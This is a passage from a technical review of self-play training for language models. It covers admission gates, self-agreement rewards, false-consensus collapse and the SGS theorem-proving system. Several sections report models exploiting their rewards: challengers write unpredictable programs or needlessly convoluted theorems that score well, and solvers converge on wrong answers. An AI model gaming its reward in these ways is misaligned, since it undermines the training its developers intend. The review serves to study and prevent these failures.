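However, the untrained model already scored 53.2% when it had access to the interpreter, so training without the tool reward left it worse than no training at all. R-Zero, which uses no tool, reached 54.7%. The comparison suggests that the tool reward kept training from making the model worse in this system, but not that more tool calls make a task more useful. The benchmarks cover mathematics and general reasoning, not the kind of work that the shop and household environments require. The answers used in training are also majority-vote pseudo-labels.

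### Aiming tasks at observed failures

A solver can fail two tasks for different reasons even when its solve rate and number of tool calls are the same on both. In *Learning What to Practice*, Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026) try to identify why the solver fails and use the reason to write the next tasks. Their system, DiagEvo, trains only on mathematics questions, but its approach could also apply to agents.

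In one example, two attempts at log₂(*x* − 1) + log₂(*x* − 5) = 3 both reach *x* = 3 ± 2√3. Only the attempt that agrees with the majority checks that *x* is greater than 5, which rules out the smaller value. A separate language model, the diagnostician, compares the attempts, finds the earliest difference in their reasoning and describes the error in general terms, which is that the solver doesn't check whether its solutions are valid in the original equation. DiagEvo stores this cause in a memory and marks it "Active".

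The challenger then writes new questions about Active causes, choosing those that recur often more frequently. It also continues to write questions freely, so that it can discover other weaknesses. The probability of free exploration is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{1 + F_t/(0.5F_1)}$$

where *F*<sub>t</sub> counts the recorded failures for causes that are still Active and *F*₁ is the count after the first round. If the two counts are equal, a third of the questions are free. If the current count falls to a quarter of the original, two thirds are free.

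When the solver's answers to questions about a cause agree at least 70% of the time on average, DiagEvo marks the cause as "Mastered" and stops targeting it directly. It may still combine the cause with a related "Active" one in a new question. In the example, agreement rose from 48.2% to 65.6% and then 75.0%. In an earlier attempt, the solver accepted both 3 and −2 as solutions to √(*x* + 6) = *x*, but in a later one it tested them and correctly rejected −2.

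On Qwen3-8B-Base, the full system averaged 72.3% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 69.5% for free exploration alone and 70.1% for targeted questions alone. R-Zero reached 67.8% and DARC 71.1%. Diagnosis and memory maintenance took only 5.7% of the training time. The full system's score peaked after five rounds and fell to 71.4% by the seventh, while free exploration peaked after three. The researchers used 600 labelled questions to choose settings and the best checkpoint, so the system as tested partly depended on human labels.

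The results support targeting failures, but finding, explaining and repairing a weakness require different evidence. Finding one requires a recurring failure and a reliable evaluator. DiagEvo treats disagreement with the majority as failure, so if the majority is wrong, the diagnostician may record correct reasoning as an error.

Two attempts can differ in several ways, and the earliest difference didn't necessarily cause the wrong answer, so an explanation needs a further test. To test the explanation about invalid solutions, researchers could write pairs of equations that are as similar as possible, except that only one in each pair produces an invalid solution. If the explanation is right, the solver should fail mainly on the equations that produce invalid solutions.

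Showing that a weakness has been repaired requires new tasks with independently checked answers. DiagEvo's "Mastered" label isn't sufficient because it measures agreement between the solver's answers. A solver that failed to reject −2 in ten of twelve attempts would have 83% agreement on the wrong answer. If it did this consistently, DiagEvo would mark the weakness as Mastered.

Wei, Ding and colleagues have some independent evidence that the solver improved. They tested it after five rounds on 200 questions with human-verified answers. Its majority answer was correct 65% of the time with free exploration, 72% when they added the memory, and 75% when they also filtered out questions with close votes. These results show that the solver became more accurate overall, but not which recorded weaknesses it overcame.

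Environments with executable checks could make this kind of diagnosis more reliable. Self-play SWE-RL finds failed repairs by running tests, and Explorer-Zero's subtasks can show roughly where an attempt stopped, but neither system identifies the cause. Wei, Ding and colleagues describe TRACE, which compares successful and failed attempts in an agent's target environment, identifies missing abilities and generates verifiable environments for practising them. To show that this practice had fixed a weakness, researchers would still need to test the agent on new tasks that require the missing ability.

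## Task validity and the gate that admits tasks to training

A failed attempt reveals a weakness in the solver only if the task was valid. A valid task is well formed, can be solved from the information given, and has a fixed rule for checking whether a response is correct. More than one response may be correct. For example, if the task is to find an input that makes a program print 5, many inputs may work.

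The question "What does this program print?" isn't well formed if the program contains a syntax error. If the program prints a file that the solver can't see, nobody could work out the answer from the question. If the program prints a random number, an answer that matches one run may not match the next.

To save computation, Zhao and colleagues ran each program only twice when checking for random outputs in Absolute Zero. A program that prints the result of a coin flip passes this check half the time, but with ten runs it would pass about once in 500 tries.

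Other kinds of task need different checks. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) generates tasks for agents that operate a computer. Much like Self-Challenging, it tests each task's scoring program on successes and near misses, but it also requires the program to give the starting state a score of 0. This catches tasks that are already complete, such as "turn on the Wi-Fi" when it is already on, which an agent could pass by doing nothing. If a scoring program still fails these tests after two rounds of repair, the system discards the task. *Tempo-Zero* (2026), which generates questions about videos, checks among other things that a question's wording doesn't give away its answer.

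### Separating the gate from the reward

The admission gate determines which tasks the solver trains on, and the reward determines how that training changes the model. Most attempts to stabilize self-play have focused on the reward. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately and argue that the gate matters more.

One model, Qwen3-4B-Base, played both roles for up to 700 training steps. The challenger wrote a Python function and an input, and the solver had to predict the printed output. With the gate on, a task entered the training pool only if the program ran and gave the same output twice. With the gate off, every response the system could parse entered the pool.

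The solver received either a correctness reward, which was 1 for matching Python's output and 0 otherwise, or a self-agreement reward, which was the share of its 16 attempts that gave the same answer, whether or not that answer was correct. The challenger always earned 1 − *s*, with *s* calculated against either Python's output or the output the challenger had claimed.

The researchers repeated everything on a twin task, an artificial language whose expressions combine two integers using 15 operators. For example, MAX(*x*, ADD(*y*, 3)) equals 5 when *x* is 5 and *y* is 1. The model has no prior experience of this language, and a valid expression always gives exactly one integer. The gate admits an expression only if it has a value for all 25 combinations of *x* and *y* from −2 to 2. It therefore rejects DIV(*x*, *y*), which fails when *y* is 0.

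The table gives accuracy on test questions for the seven configurations:

| Gate | Challenger's reference | Solver's reward | Python | Twin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | True output | True answer | 71% | 61% |
| On | True output | Self-agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Its own claim | Self-agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | True output | True answer | 0.2% | 50% |
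| Off | Its own claim | True answer | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | True output | Self-agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Its own claim | Self-agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

On Python, the solver learned in every run that used the gate, and training collapsed in every run without it. The same thing happened on two other tests, predicting a program's input and writing code. Most surprisingly, with the gate on, a solver that never received a true answer did almost as well as one that did.

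### How a solver comes to agree on a wrong answer

Suppose a program prints 12. Nine of the solver's 16 attempts answer 10, five answer 12, and the other two answer 8 and 14. The table compares the advantages that GRPO calculates from the two rewards:

| Answer | Attempts | Self-agreement reward | Advantage from self-agreement | Advantage from true answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 (wrong) | 9 | 9/16 | +0.80 | −0.67 |
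| 12 (correct) | 5 | 5/16 | −0.62 | +1.48 |
| 8 and 14 (wrong) | 1 each | 1/16 | −2.04 | −0.67 |

Under self-agreement, the update makes the wrong answer, 10, more likely and the correct answer, 12, less likely. As more attempts answer 10, the reward for that answer rises towards 1. Once all 16 attempts agree, the solver gets no further signal from this task, so its reward does not move it back towards 12.

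Pu and colleagues track this process by subtracting the solver's true accuracy from its average self-agreement reward. In the example, the reward averages 0.42 and the accuracy is 0.31, so the gap is 11 percentage points. The gap reaches 100 points when all the attempts agree on the wrong answer, 10. In both ungated Python runs with self-agreement, it came close to 100 points within about 200 steps.

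If most attempts had answered 12, the same reward would have helped the solver. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove that training with a majority-vote reward converges on the answer that was most common at the start, provided that the majority never changes and each update makes its answer more likely. They also trained a model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, using a related reward for confidence. For only 3 of the problems, training changed whether the model's preferred answer was correct.

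A reward for exploration can prevent this kind of collapse but can't correct a wrong majority answer. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyse a bonus for rare answers in a simplified model with one leading answer. For groups of 16, preventing collapse takes a bonus weight above about 0.37 if the bonus is added before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, and two to three times that if it is added afterwards. They also prove that exploration which treats all answers alike doesn't change how the answers rank. When they trained a language model on mathematics problems, the bonus kept more correct answers among the samples but lowered the accuracy of a single attempt.

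Collapse can also spread from one question to all of them. A solver that gives the same answer to every question always agrees with itself, so it earns the maximum reward whatever the question. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, observed almost exactly this after training a model on majority votes. The model's accuracy on held-out mathematics problems peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell. By the end, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

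The gate can prevent this without telling the solver which answer is right, probably because when a program has a fixed output, the answer most attempts agree on is usually correct. Attempts that trace the program correctly all reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. When the output isn't fixed, careful tracing no longer produces agreement, but a habit such as always answering 0 does.

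This also explains why the reward can't replace the gate. Pu and colleagues report that once the solver has settled on a false consensus, it receives more reward on invalid tasks than on valid ones, so the reward doesn't limit the influence of invalid tasks on training.

### Why true answers weren't enough on Python

Without the gate, solvers rewarded for true answers also collapsed on Python, but for a different reason. The challenger began to write programs whose output depended on side effects, on how Python displays decimal numbers, or on the order of items in a set. A set of words, for example, can print in a different order on each run. A solver may fully understand such a program and still fail to predict its output, so its reward depends little on its skill.

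The challenger's reward encouraged invalid tasks, because a program whose output nobody could predict earned the maximum, whereas under Absolute Zero's formula it would have earned nothing. Because Pu and colleagues removed the gate from a loop where this incentive was unusually strong, their result may exaggerate how badly other loops would do without a gate.

Unpredictable outputs explain why the solver stopped learning, but they explain less well why it got worse. According to *Rate or Fate?*, accuracy should fall steadily only if wrong answers pass more often than correct ones. The drop from 14% to below 1% suggests that the solver learned something harmful, perhaps a stock response that happened to match the output of many faulty programs, but the accuracy figures alone can't confirm this.

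### When a better-informed challenger does harm

Two of the ungated runs rewarded the solver for self-agreement and differed only in the challenger's reference answer. On Python, the run whose challenger had access to the true output collapsed in fewer steps. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox".

The proposed explanation is that access to the truth steers the challenger towards clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver's answers agree most easily. The solver therefore reaches a consensus sooner, but its reward ignores the truth, so nothing makes that consensus correct.

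The two reward formulas suggest another explanation. If all 16 attempts agree on a wrong answer, the solver earns the maximum reward of 1 because it agrees with itself. A challenger whose reward uses the true output also earns 1 because the solver is wrong, so it has a strong incentive to write more tasks like this. The incentive is weaker if the reward uses the challenger's own claimed output. The challenger shares its weights with the solver and may claim the same wrong answer, in which case the solver appears to succeed and the challenger earns nothing.

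The evidence for the paradox is weak. On the twin task, the run with the better-informed challenger ended at 38% and the other run at 18%, so access to the truth seems to have limited the damage there. With the gate on, the same combination of challenger and solver reached 67% on Python.

### What happens when the gate leaks

Real gates are imperfect, so Pu and colleagues also tested one that admitted every valid task and admitted each invalid one with a probability they set between 0 and 100%. They used self-agreement for the solver and the challenger's own claims as the reference.

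The share of training tasks that are invalid can be much higher than the gate's leak rate, which is the share of invalid tasks it admits. If 900 of the challenger's 1,000 tasks are invalid, a gate with a 5% leak rate admits 45 of them along with the 100 valid ones, so almost a third of the admitted tasks are invalid.

At a leak rate of 5%, the gap between self-agreement and true accuracy on the training tasks had already jumped from 16 to 44 percentage points, but accuracy at predicting outputs on test questions had barely changed, from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was still 65.1% at a leak rate of 20%, then dropped to 0.4% at 40%.

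Developers who watched only the average score across several kinds of test question would have missed this collapse. At a leak rate of 40%, the solver had almost completely lost the ability it was practising, but the average was 32.9%, slightly above its starting value of 31.3%. The average fell below its starting value only at a leak rate of 70%.

The gap gives an earlier warning, but it may overstate the early damage. An invalid task has no correct answer, so true accuracy on it is zero by definition. If almost a third of the training tasks are invalid and the solver agrees with itself on 90% of its attempts at them, the gap rises by more than 20 points even if the solver is no worse at valid tasks. This could partly explain why test accuracy held up. Pu and colleagues suggest instead that older tasks in the training pool kept the solver stable, though they acknowledge having no formal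 account of this.

To check whether the leak did harm only because it started early, they trained a model with a strict gate for 150 steps and then switched to a 5% leak. The model kept pace with the strictly gated run until step 400. It then scored 42.0% at step 450, compared with 67.4% for the strictly gated run, and 48.1% at step 500, compared with 68.6%. This result is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, in which a 5% leak from the first step lowered the score by less than one point. Results may vary a lot between runs, in which case the thresholds of 5% and 40% are only rough.

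These thresholds look low compared with results from training on fixed sets of problems. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the correct answers in such sets with the model's own most common wrong answer. Most models still did about as well with 30% of the answers wrong as they did with clean data. The analysis in *Rate or Fate?* also implies that leaks of this size should only slow learning.

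Pu and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback within the loop, where invalid tasks influence what the challenger writes next. This is plausible, but another important difference is that the fixed-set studies gave the solver reference answers, most of them correct, whereas the leak experiment used self-agreement, which can fail even on valid tasks. A better way to test the feedback explanation would be to record the leaked tasks from one run and train a second solver on them with the challenger switched off.

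### Whether the gate matters more than the reward

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough to keep self-play stable and that no reward can do so without one. Their Python results fit this conclusion, but they come from one family of tasks, one 4-billion-parameter model and one training recipe. They also cover only two solver rewards and one formula for the challenger, so they can't show that every reward would fail without a strict gate.

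The twin task is the main evidence against the second half of the claim. Without the gate, solvers rewarded for true answers finished close to their starting accuracy, while those rewarded for self-agreement fell well below it, so on this task the solver's reward determined whether an ungated run collapsed. Pu and colleagues reply that the artificial language itself acts as a gate, because its expressions can't have ambiguous outputs. But the solvers rewarded for self-agreement collapsed even with this protection.

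The gate and true answers may protect against different problems, which would explain the results on both tasks. On the twin task, an ungated pool can contain expressions that have no value. A solver rewarded for true answers should earn nothing on these and learn nothing from them, while a solver rewarded for self-agreement can earn full reward. On the Python task, the pool can also contain programs whose output varies from run to run, which makes even a reward based on true outputs unreliable.

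The twin task results are also weak evidence that the gate improves learning. Each score comes from 150 questions, so its standard error is about 4 percentage points. The gated runs finished 7 to 10 points above the starting accuracy, and the best ungated run finished only 2 points below the worst gated run.

Longer runs cast doubt on the first half of the claim, that a strict gate is enough. He et al. trained a model with majority votes on a fixed collection of existing mathematics problems with known answers, so invalid tasks are an unlikely cause of failure. Even with the most stable settings they could find, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The gated runs of Pu et al. lasted at most 700 steps, so the gate may only have delayed the collapse of the solvers rewarded for self-agreement. The comparison is imperfect because the challenger in Pu et al. supplied new tasks, and predicting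 a program's output may produce fewer shared mistakes than competition mathematics.

For Python tasks, the question matters little in practice, because running a program to check that it is valid also produces its true output. A developer who can build this gate can also reward true answers, and the training run that did both had the highest Python score.

The choice is harder for questions in ordinary language, where a program usually cannot confirm that a question has exactly one answer. *SCOPE* (2026), a self-play system for open-ended tasks based on documents, uses a fixed copy of the original model as its gate. Without the gate, the challenger drifted towards generic tasks unrelated to the documents, so the gate is useful outside programming too. But the same fixed model also scores the solver's responses, so an error in interpreting a document may lead it to admit an invalid task and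 then reward a wrong response to it.

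## Valid tasks that teach nothing and why long runs stall

A task can pass every validity check, have the right solve rate and still teach the solver nothing useful. For example, a challenger can start with the theorem "if *a* and *b* are positive whole numbers, then *a* + *b* is positive" and extend the conclusion to "*a* + *b* is positive, or *a*² = 7*b*, or *ab* is a perfect square". The longer theorem is valid because adding "or" and another claim to a true statement can't make it false. It's harder because the solver has to work out which alternative to prove, but the proof needs no mathematics beyond what the original needed.

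Other valid tasks are useless because they repeat what the solver has already practised or are unrelated to what developers want it to learn. The admission gate that Pu and colleagues tested would let all of these through. A solve-rate reward can't detect them either because, as *CompassPlay* points out, equally difficult tasks can differ in their training value. Training the challenger probably makes this worse, since adding alternatives to a conclusion is much easier than finding a new idea.

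### Repetition behind varied wording

Many systems penalize repetitive questions, but R-Zero's penalty only compares the wording of questions within one batch. For example, one question might ask how many rabbits there are if chickens and rabbits have 20 heads and 56 legs, and another might ask how many cars there are if 20 cars and motorbikes have 56 wheels. The wording differs, but both questions reduce to *x* + *y* = 20 and 2*x* + 4*y* = 56. The challenger can also reuse ideas from earlier iterations, because the penalty doesn't compare new questions with old ones.

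*R-Diverse* reports that R-Zero's repetition penalty fell during training, which suggested growing variety, while the questions became more similar both to each other and to those of earlier iterations. *R-Diverse* instead uses a coding model to turn each question into a short Python program with generic variable names, and compares the programs rather than the wording. It also stores old questions, penalizes new ones that resemble them, and mixes some of the old ones into the solver's training.

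With this remedy, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 50.68 in mathematics after three iterations and 52.59 after five, compared with 49.07 for R-Zero after three. Some of the gain may come from practising old questions again rather than from greater variety.

Turning a question into a program works only if the question has a step-by-step solution. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) lists loss of variety as an open problem in fields where no program can check the answers. According to the paper, challengers in these fields are likely to favour tidy, familiar tasks and neglect rarer ones, such as those involving subtle metaphors. Attacks in red-teaming loops can also become less varied.

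### A third role that judges the tasks

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that self-play stalls in long runs because the challenger learns to write artificially complicated problems. They tested a remedy, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), on a fixed set of 3,323 theorems written for the proof checker Lean 4, aiming to prove as many as possible. Most of the theorems were automatically translated from problems ranging from school to undergraduate level.

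Three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write Lean proofs, act as solver, challenger and "Guide". One round works as follows:

1. The solver makes eight attempts at each of the 3,323 target theorems, and Lean checks the proofs.
2. For each target that the solver has never proved, the challenger reads the target and writes a simpler theorem that should help.
3. The solver makes eight attempts at each of these practice theorems.
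4. The Guide, whose weights stay fixed, scores each practice theorem for its relevance to the target and for clarity.
5. The solver trains on its correct proofs of targets and practice theorems, leaving out any theorem that it proved in more than half of its attempts. The challenger trains on the product of a solve-rate reward and the Guide's score.

The solve-rate reward is 1 − *s*, but it is zero if the solver never succeeds or if the practice theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. The Guide rates relevance from 0 to 5 and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and also looks for redundant premises. Its score is

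$$\text{relevance} + (2 - \text{complexity}) + (1 - \text{redundancy})$$

where redundancy is 1 if there are unnecessary premises and 0 otherwise. The maximum is 8, and a complexity rating of 3 or 4 makes the whole score zero. These are the rewards for three practice theorems without redundant premises, each of which the solver proves in two of eight attempts:

| Practice theorem | Relevance | Complexity | Guide's score | Challenger's reward |
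| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directly useful, with a simple conclusion | 4 | 0 | 7 | 5.25 |
| Unrelated to the target, with a simple conclusion | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3.00 |
| Directly useful, but with several unrelated alternatives | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

A reward based only on the solve rate would treat all three alike. SGS multiplies its two rewards, so a task with a Guide score of zero earns nothing even if its difficulty is right. The rubric penalizes complexity much more than irrelevance, though, since a clear but unrelated theorem still earns more than half as much as a useful one.

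After 200 rounds, SGS had proved more of the targets than the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved with four attempts at each. This doesn't show that the small model is a better prover in general, because it trained on these targets throughout and took 6.3 million generations, or about 1,900 per target, to overtake the large one. SGS's total also counts any theorem it proved at least once during the run.

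The comparison with plain reinforcement learning is more informative. Bailey and colleagues tuned three methods that train on the targets without a challenger, and used the best one as the baseline. SGS passed the baseline's estimated ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds, and its own estimated ceiling was 7% higher.

The baseline failed to prove 1,346 of the targets in 4 million generations, and SGS proved almost 10% of these in 8 million. This suggests that practice theorems can help the solver with some problems it would otherwise keep failing. But SGS had twice as many generations, and the 1,346 targets are the failures of a single run, so a second run of the baseline would probably have proved some of them too.

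### What happened without each part

Without the Guide, the challenger began to produce many more practice theorems after about 4 million generations that, judging by the solve rate, the solver could learn from. These theorems had long conclusions with many alternatives joined by "or". Over 80% of the generated theorems came to have such conclusions, compared with less than 10% of the targets, and the average conclusion became almost ten times as long as in the targets.

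The effect on the number of targets proved was much smaller. The estimated ceiling was 65.5% without the Guide and 67.1% with it, both much better than the baseline. The solver evidently still learned something useful, either before the collapse or from the convoluted theorems.

Showing the challenger the unproved targets seems to have mattered more. In another run, Bailey and colleagues removed both the Guide and the targets from the challenger's prompt and asked it for any theorem that was neither trivial nor too difficult. The challenger wrote many theorems of suitable difficulty, but the solver proved no more targets than the baseline did.

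A frozen challenger can't collapse, since it never learns to exploit its reward. It helped the solver beat the baseline, but by less than a trained challenger did, even one without the Guide. The solver soon mastered the kind of theorem the frozen challenger wrote, which left it with less useful practice. This is some of the better evidence that training the challenger helps in long runs. The experiments with R-Zero and DARC were much shorter and couldn't settle the question.

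*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) reports a similar result for a model trained to turn written descriptions into optimization problems. Leaving the challenger untrained lowered accuracy from 81.6% to 75.1% on one average and from 90.3% to 84.3% on another. Removing the store of earlier tasks lowered accuracy slightly more, to 72.9% and 83.2%.

The solver can also cause a stall. When Bailey and colleagues trained it with CISPO, which compares attempts within a group much as GRPO does, its answers quickly lost variety. Eight nearly identical attempts usually all succeed or all fail, and the challenger gets no reward in either case. The challenger therefore had almost no signal to learn from, and SGS did no better than CISPO without a challenger. The solver's answers stayed varied under the simpler method that SGS normally uses. Bailey and colleagues suggest that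 CISPO might also work with an added reward for variety or a penalty for drifting from the original model.

### How far to trust the Guide and the ceilings

The Guide is a language model whose judgement depended on people. During a long test run, Bailey and colleagues read the generated theorems, identified flaws and changed the Guide's prompt to penalize them. The final rubric explicitly names disjunctions, which probably explains why they stayed rare. A challenger in another field, or in a longer run, might find a kind of useless complexity that the rubric doesn't mention. Bailey and colleagues expect that harder problems will need a Guide that learns during training which practice theorems help.

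The ceilings are extrapolations. If *C* is the number of generations so far and *R*<sub>C</sub> is the share of targets proved, the fitted curve is

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where *R*₀ is the starting share and *A* is the ceiling. The other two parameters set the curve's midpoint and steepness. When Bailey and colleagues fitted it to random halves of the data, the ceiling had a standard deviation of 1.1%. Leaving out the last 30% of the run lowered it by 1.6%.

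These checks measure how much the fit depends on the choice of data points, but not how much the result would change between training runs. They make the 7% advantage over the baseline look fairly solid. The Guide's advantage of 1.6 percentage points is much less certain, although the version with the Guide was ahead throughout the observed training too. Some of the targets left unsolved at the 67.1% ceiling may be false rather than too hard for the solver. Bailey and colleagues removed theorems that GPT-5 mini judged impossible to prove, but this filter could have missed some.

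### When a loop could keep growing

SGS is meant to keep a practical loop from stalling. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) ask under what conditions a loop could keep growing forever. They treat theorems as points in a graph and link two theorems if any solver of the type in training would do about equally well on both. The challenger starts from a theorem the solver has learned and moves to one of its neighbours at random.

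Their result needs five assumptions, the last of which is simplified here:

1. The loop starts with a collection of theorems whose proofs it knows.
2. If the solver trains on theorems with known proofs, it learns to prove all but a small fraction ε of them with a success rate of at least *p*.
3. Any solver's success rates on two neighbouring theorems differ by at most *p*/2.
4. The challenger can find all the neighbours of any theorem.
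5. The graph is infinite and well connected. For any finite set of theorems, if you add up the number of links each theorem has, at least a fraction 1/κ of that total leads out of the set.

A solver that proves a theorem with a success rate of at least *p* can prove each neighbour with a rate of at least *p*/2, so repeated attempts will find a proof. The new proofs then become training data for the next round. Chen and Li show that, with high probability, the number of theorems the solver can prove after *t* rounds is at least a constant times

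$$\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-\frac{1}{2\kappa^2}}\right)^{2t}$$

This grows exponentially if ε is less than 1/(2κ²). For example, in an infinite tree where each theorem has three neighbours, κ is 3, so the training error must be below about 5.6%. With an error of 1%, the formula gives growth of at least about 10% per round.

A chain of theorems doesn't meet the fifth assumption, because a stretch of it, however long, has only two links leading out. The "tunnel-vision" challenger that keeps adding digits to multiplication problems moves along something like a chain. Chen and Li illustrate their graph with a family of theorems about discrete logarithms, but these form a finite ring and don't meet the assumption either.

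The result depends heavily on its assumptions. The second lets a solver of fixed design keep learning no matter how many theorems there are, and the third ensures that the next theorem is always within reach. The result therefore identifies conditions whose failure could make real loops stall, but it doesn't predict that they will grow exponentially.

The challenger in this theory never adapts to the solver, which Chen and Li acknowledge as a limitation. Each round starts from the results of the previous one, so the challenger doesn't run out of theorems. The frozen challenger in SGS kept receiving targets from the same shrinking list, which may partly explain why its tasks became too easy. But starting from proved theorems isn't enough by itself. The earlier system STP does this, and SGS overtook it after about a million generations.

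Chen and Li point out that the number of provable theorems is also a poor measure of progress, because it includes endless variations on the same arithmetic problem. They propose counting all the theorems within τ steps of one the solver can prove. If two solvers can each prove six theorems, the one whose theorems are spread across different parts of the graph will usually have more theorems within τ steps.

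They derive a measure of diversity for training tasks from this idea. Start from a random training theorem, take τ random steps, and let *q*(*x*) be the chance of ending at theorem *x*. Let π(*x*) be the share of time that an endless random walk would spend there. The diversity is

$$\text{Div} = \frac{1}{\sum_x q(x)^2/\pi(x)}$$

If the endless walk visits all *N* theorems equally often, and the short walks end evenly across *m* of them, the diversity is *m*/*N*. A challenger that chooses its steps to increase this number should leave a cluster of similar theorems sooner. Chen and Li prove this for one special type of clustered graph, but they don't test it on a language model. The measure also doesn't account for relevance, so a challenger could score well by exploring mathematics that nobody wants the solver to learn.

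### The learnable-information argument

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, offer a more general explanation of why loops stall. Their argument has five steps:

1. When one model sets the tasks, solves them and judges the answers, everything it trains on comes from its own weights.
2. Transforming a fixed source can't add information in the standard sense of information theory.
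3. It can still make information easier to learn for a model with limited computing power. Multiplying 101 by 103 is easier than finding the factors of 10,403, so a challenger can cheaply write factoring problems that the solver has to work at.
4. How much a model can learn from a task depends on the model. If the task is too simple, there is little left to learn, and if it is too hard, the answer looks like noise.
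5. Lasting improvement therefore requires the amount of learnable information to increase from round to round, and a rising reward doesn't guarantee this.

They derive three requirements from this. Improvements in the solver must carry over to the challenger and evaluator, the model must gain parameters or reasoning time as it learns, and the loop must search for outside information.

The fifth step seems stronger than necessary, because a solver that learned one new technique of about the same size each round would keep improving without any increase in learnable information per round. The requirement that capacity grow is more plausible in the long run, and it conflicts with Chen and Li's assumption that one type of solver can keep learning indefinitely. SGS used a single model size, so its results can't show which view is right.

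Liu, Qi and colleagues measure learnable information with a quantity called epiplexity. They look for the model that minimizes the sum of two numbers, the bits needed to describe the model and the bits needed to encode the data using it. The first number is the epiplexity, and the second counts as randomness. In practice, they estimate epiplexity by training a model on the data and adding up how much better the trained model predicts each part than it did when it first saw that part.

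They ran Absolute Zero's method on a 3-billion-parameter model for nine iterations and obtained these estimates, in thousands of bits:

| Task type | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Induction | 75.7 | 76.7 | 458.9 | 459.6 | 76.5 | 76.7 | 462.1 | 77.2 | 474.3 |
| Abduction | 48.8 | 49.4 | 49.2 | 162.5 | 50.2 | 177.6 | 181.3 | 183.3 | 49.2 |
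| Deduction | 146.2 | 156.3 | 148.9 | 157.4 | 45.4 | 45.2 | 151.7 | 151.8 | 160.0 |

Meanwhile, the solver's average reward rose on all three types of task, going from 0.147 to 0.941 on abduction. Liu, Qi and colleagues conclude that the reward can improve steadily while learnable information fluctuates.

I don't find these numbers very convincing, because the estimates for each type of task jump between two levels with almost nothing in between. The method takes its estimate from whichever training epoch gives the shortest total description, so the jumps may only reflect a change of epoch. Liu, Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is new and not yet widely validated. They also acknowledge that learnable information may be useless for the task developers care about, so even a perfect measure of it wouldn't identify irrelevant tasks.

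### Where new information can enter

The first step of the argument describes a loop with majority votes fairly well, but not one with a verifier. When Lean rejects a proof or Python runs a program, the result doesn't come from the model's weights and can contradict the model's prediction. The solver couldn't have reliably worked out the result alone, even though it follows in principle from the rules and the program and so may add little information in the standard sense. Go programs learned by self-play from rules that fit on a page, so a fixed amount of information doesn't have to limit a system to weak performance.

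Information about which tasks are worth learning must still come from outside the verifier, for example from the documents in DARC, the human examples in R-Few or the code repositories in Self-play SWE-RL. In SGS, it came from the targets and from the people who corrected the Guide's prompt. When the challenger had neither, its theorems were valid and suitably difficult but didn't help the solver prove more targets.

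Liu, Qi and colleagues warn that a loop can exhaust a fixed collection of documents too. They want the challenger to examine the solver's failures, search for material that addresses them and write tasks that require it. They consider this a major unsolved problem because the model would have to identify gaps in its knowledge and turn them into search queries.

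## When challenger and solver agree on wrong answers

Some tasks have answers that no program can check, such as naming the architect of the station where a strike began or writing an essay that explains the strike well. A self-play loop that trains on such tasks needs a substitute for a verifier. Researchers have tried answers taken from documents, majority votes and judge models. Each of these can produce false agreement, in which the challenger and solver give the same wrong answer and the loop counts it as a success.

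### Answers from documents the solver can't see

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives one model different information in its two roles. As challenger, the model reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents and writes a question whose answer is in the passage. As solver, it sees only the question. If the passage says that a bridge opened in 1923, the challenger can ask for the year even if it didn't already know it.

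This works only if the challenger reads the passage correctly. SPICE accepts any question in the right format, which doesn't establish that the passage supports the answer. The challenger's reward for an accepted question is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(v-0.25)^2}{0.02}\right)$$

where *v* is the variance of the solver's eight scores, *s*(1 − *s*). The reward peaks at 1 when *s* is one half. Suppose the challenger writes a question with four options and marks the wrong one as correct. If the solver knows the right answer and always chooses it, the reward is only 0.04. But if the solver is guessing, about two of its eight guesses will match the wrong answer, and the reward is 0.82. The formula therefore discourages errors that the solver can recognize and rewards the ones it can't.

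SPICE raised the average scores of four base models by 5.7 to 11.9 points. The researchers also froze each role at step 200 and tested it against later versions of the other. The frozen solver's pass rate fell from 55% to 35% as the challenger trained, while later solvers raised the pass rate on the frozen challenger's questions from 55% to 85%. The drop in the frozen solver's pass rate could mean that the questions got harder, but the rate would also fall if more of the challenger's answers were wrong.

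In *Dr. Zero*, the challenger and solver can both use a search engine. The challenger starts from a document, searches for related ones and writes a question that may take several searches to answer. The solver doesn't receive the starting document but can search the same collection. It may therefore find evidence that the challenger's answer is wrong, but it is rewarded only for matching that answer.

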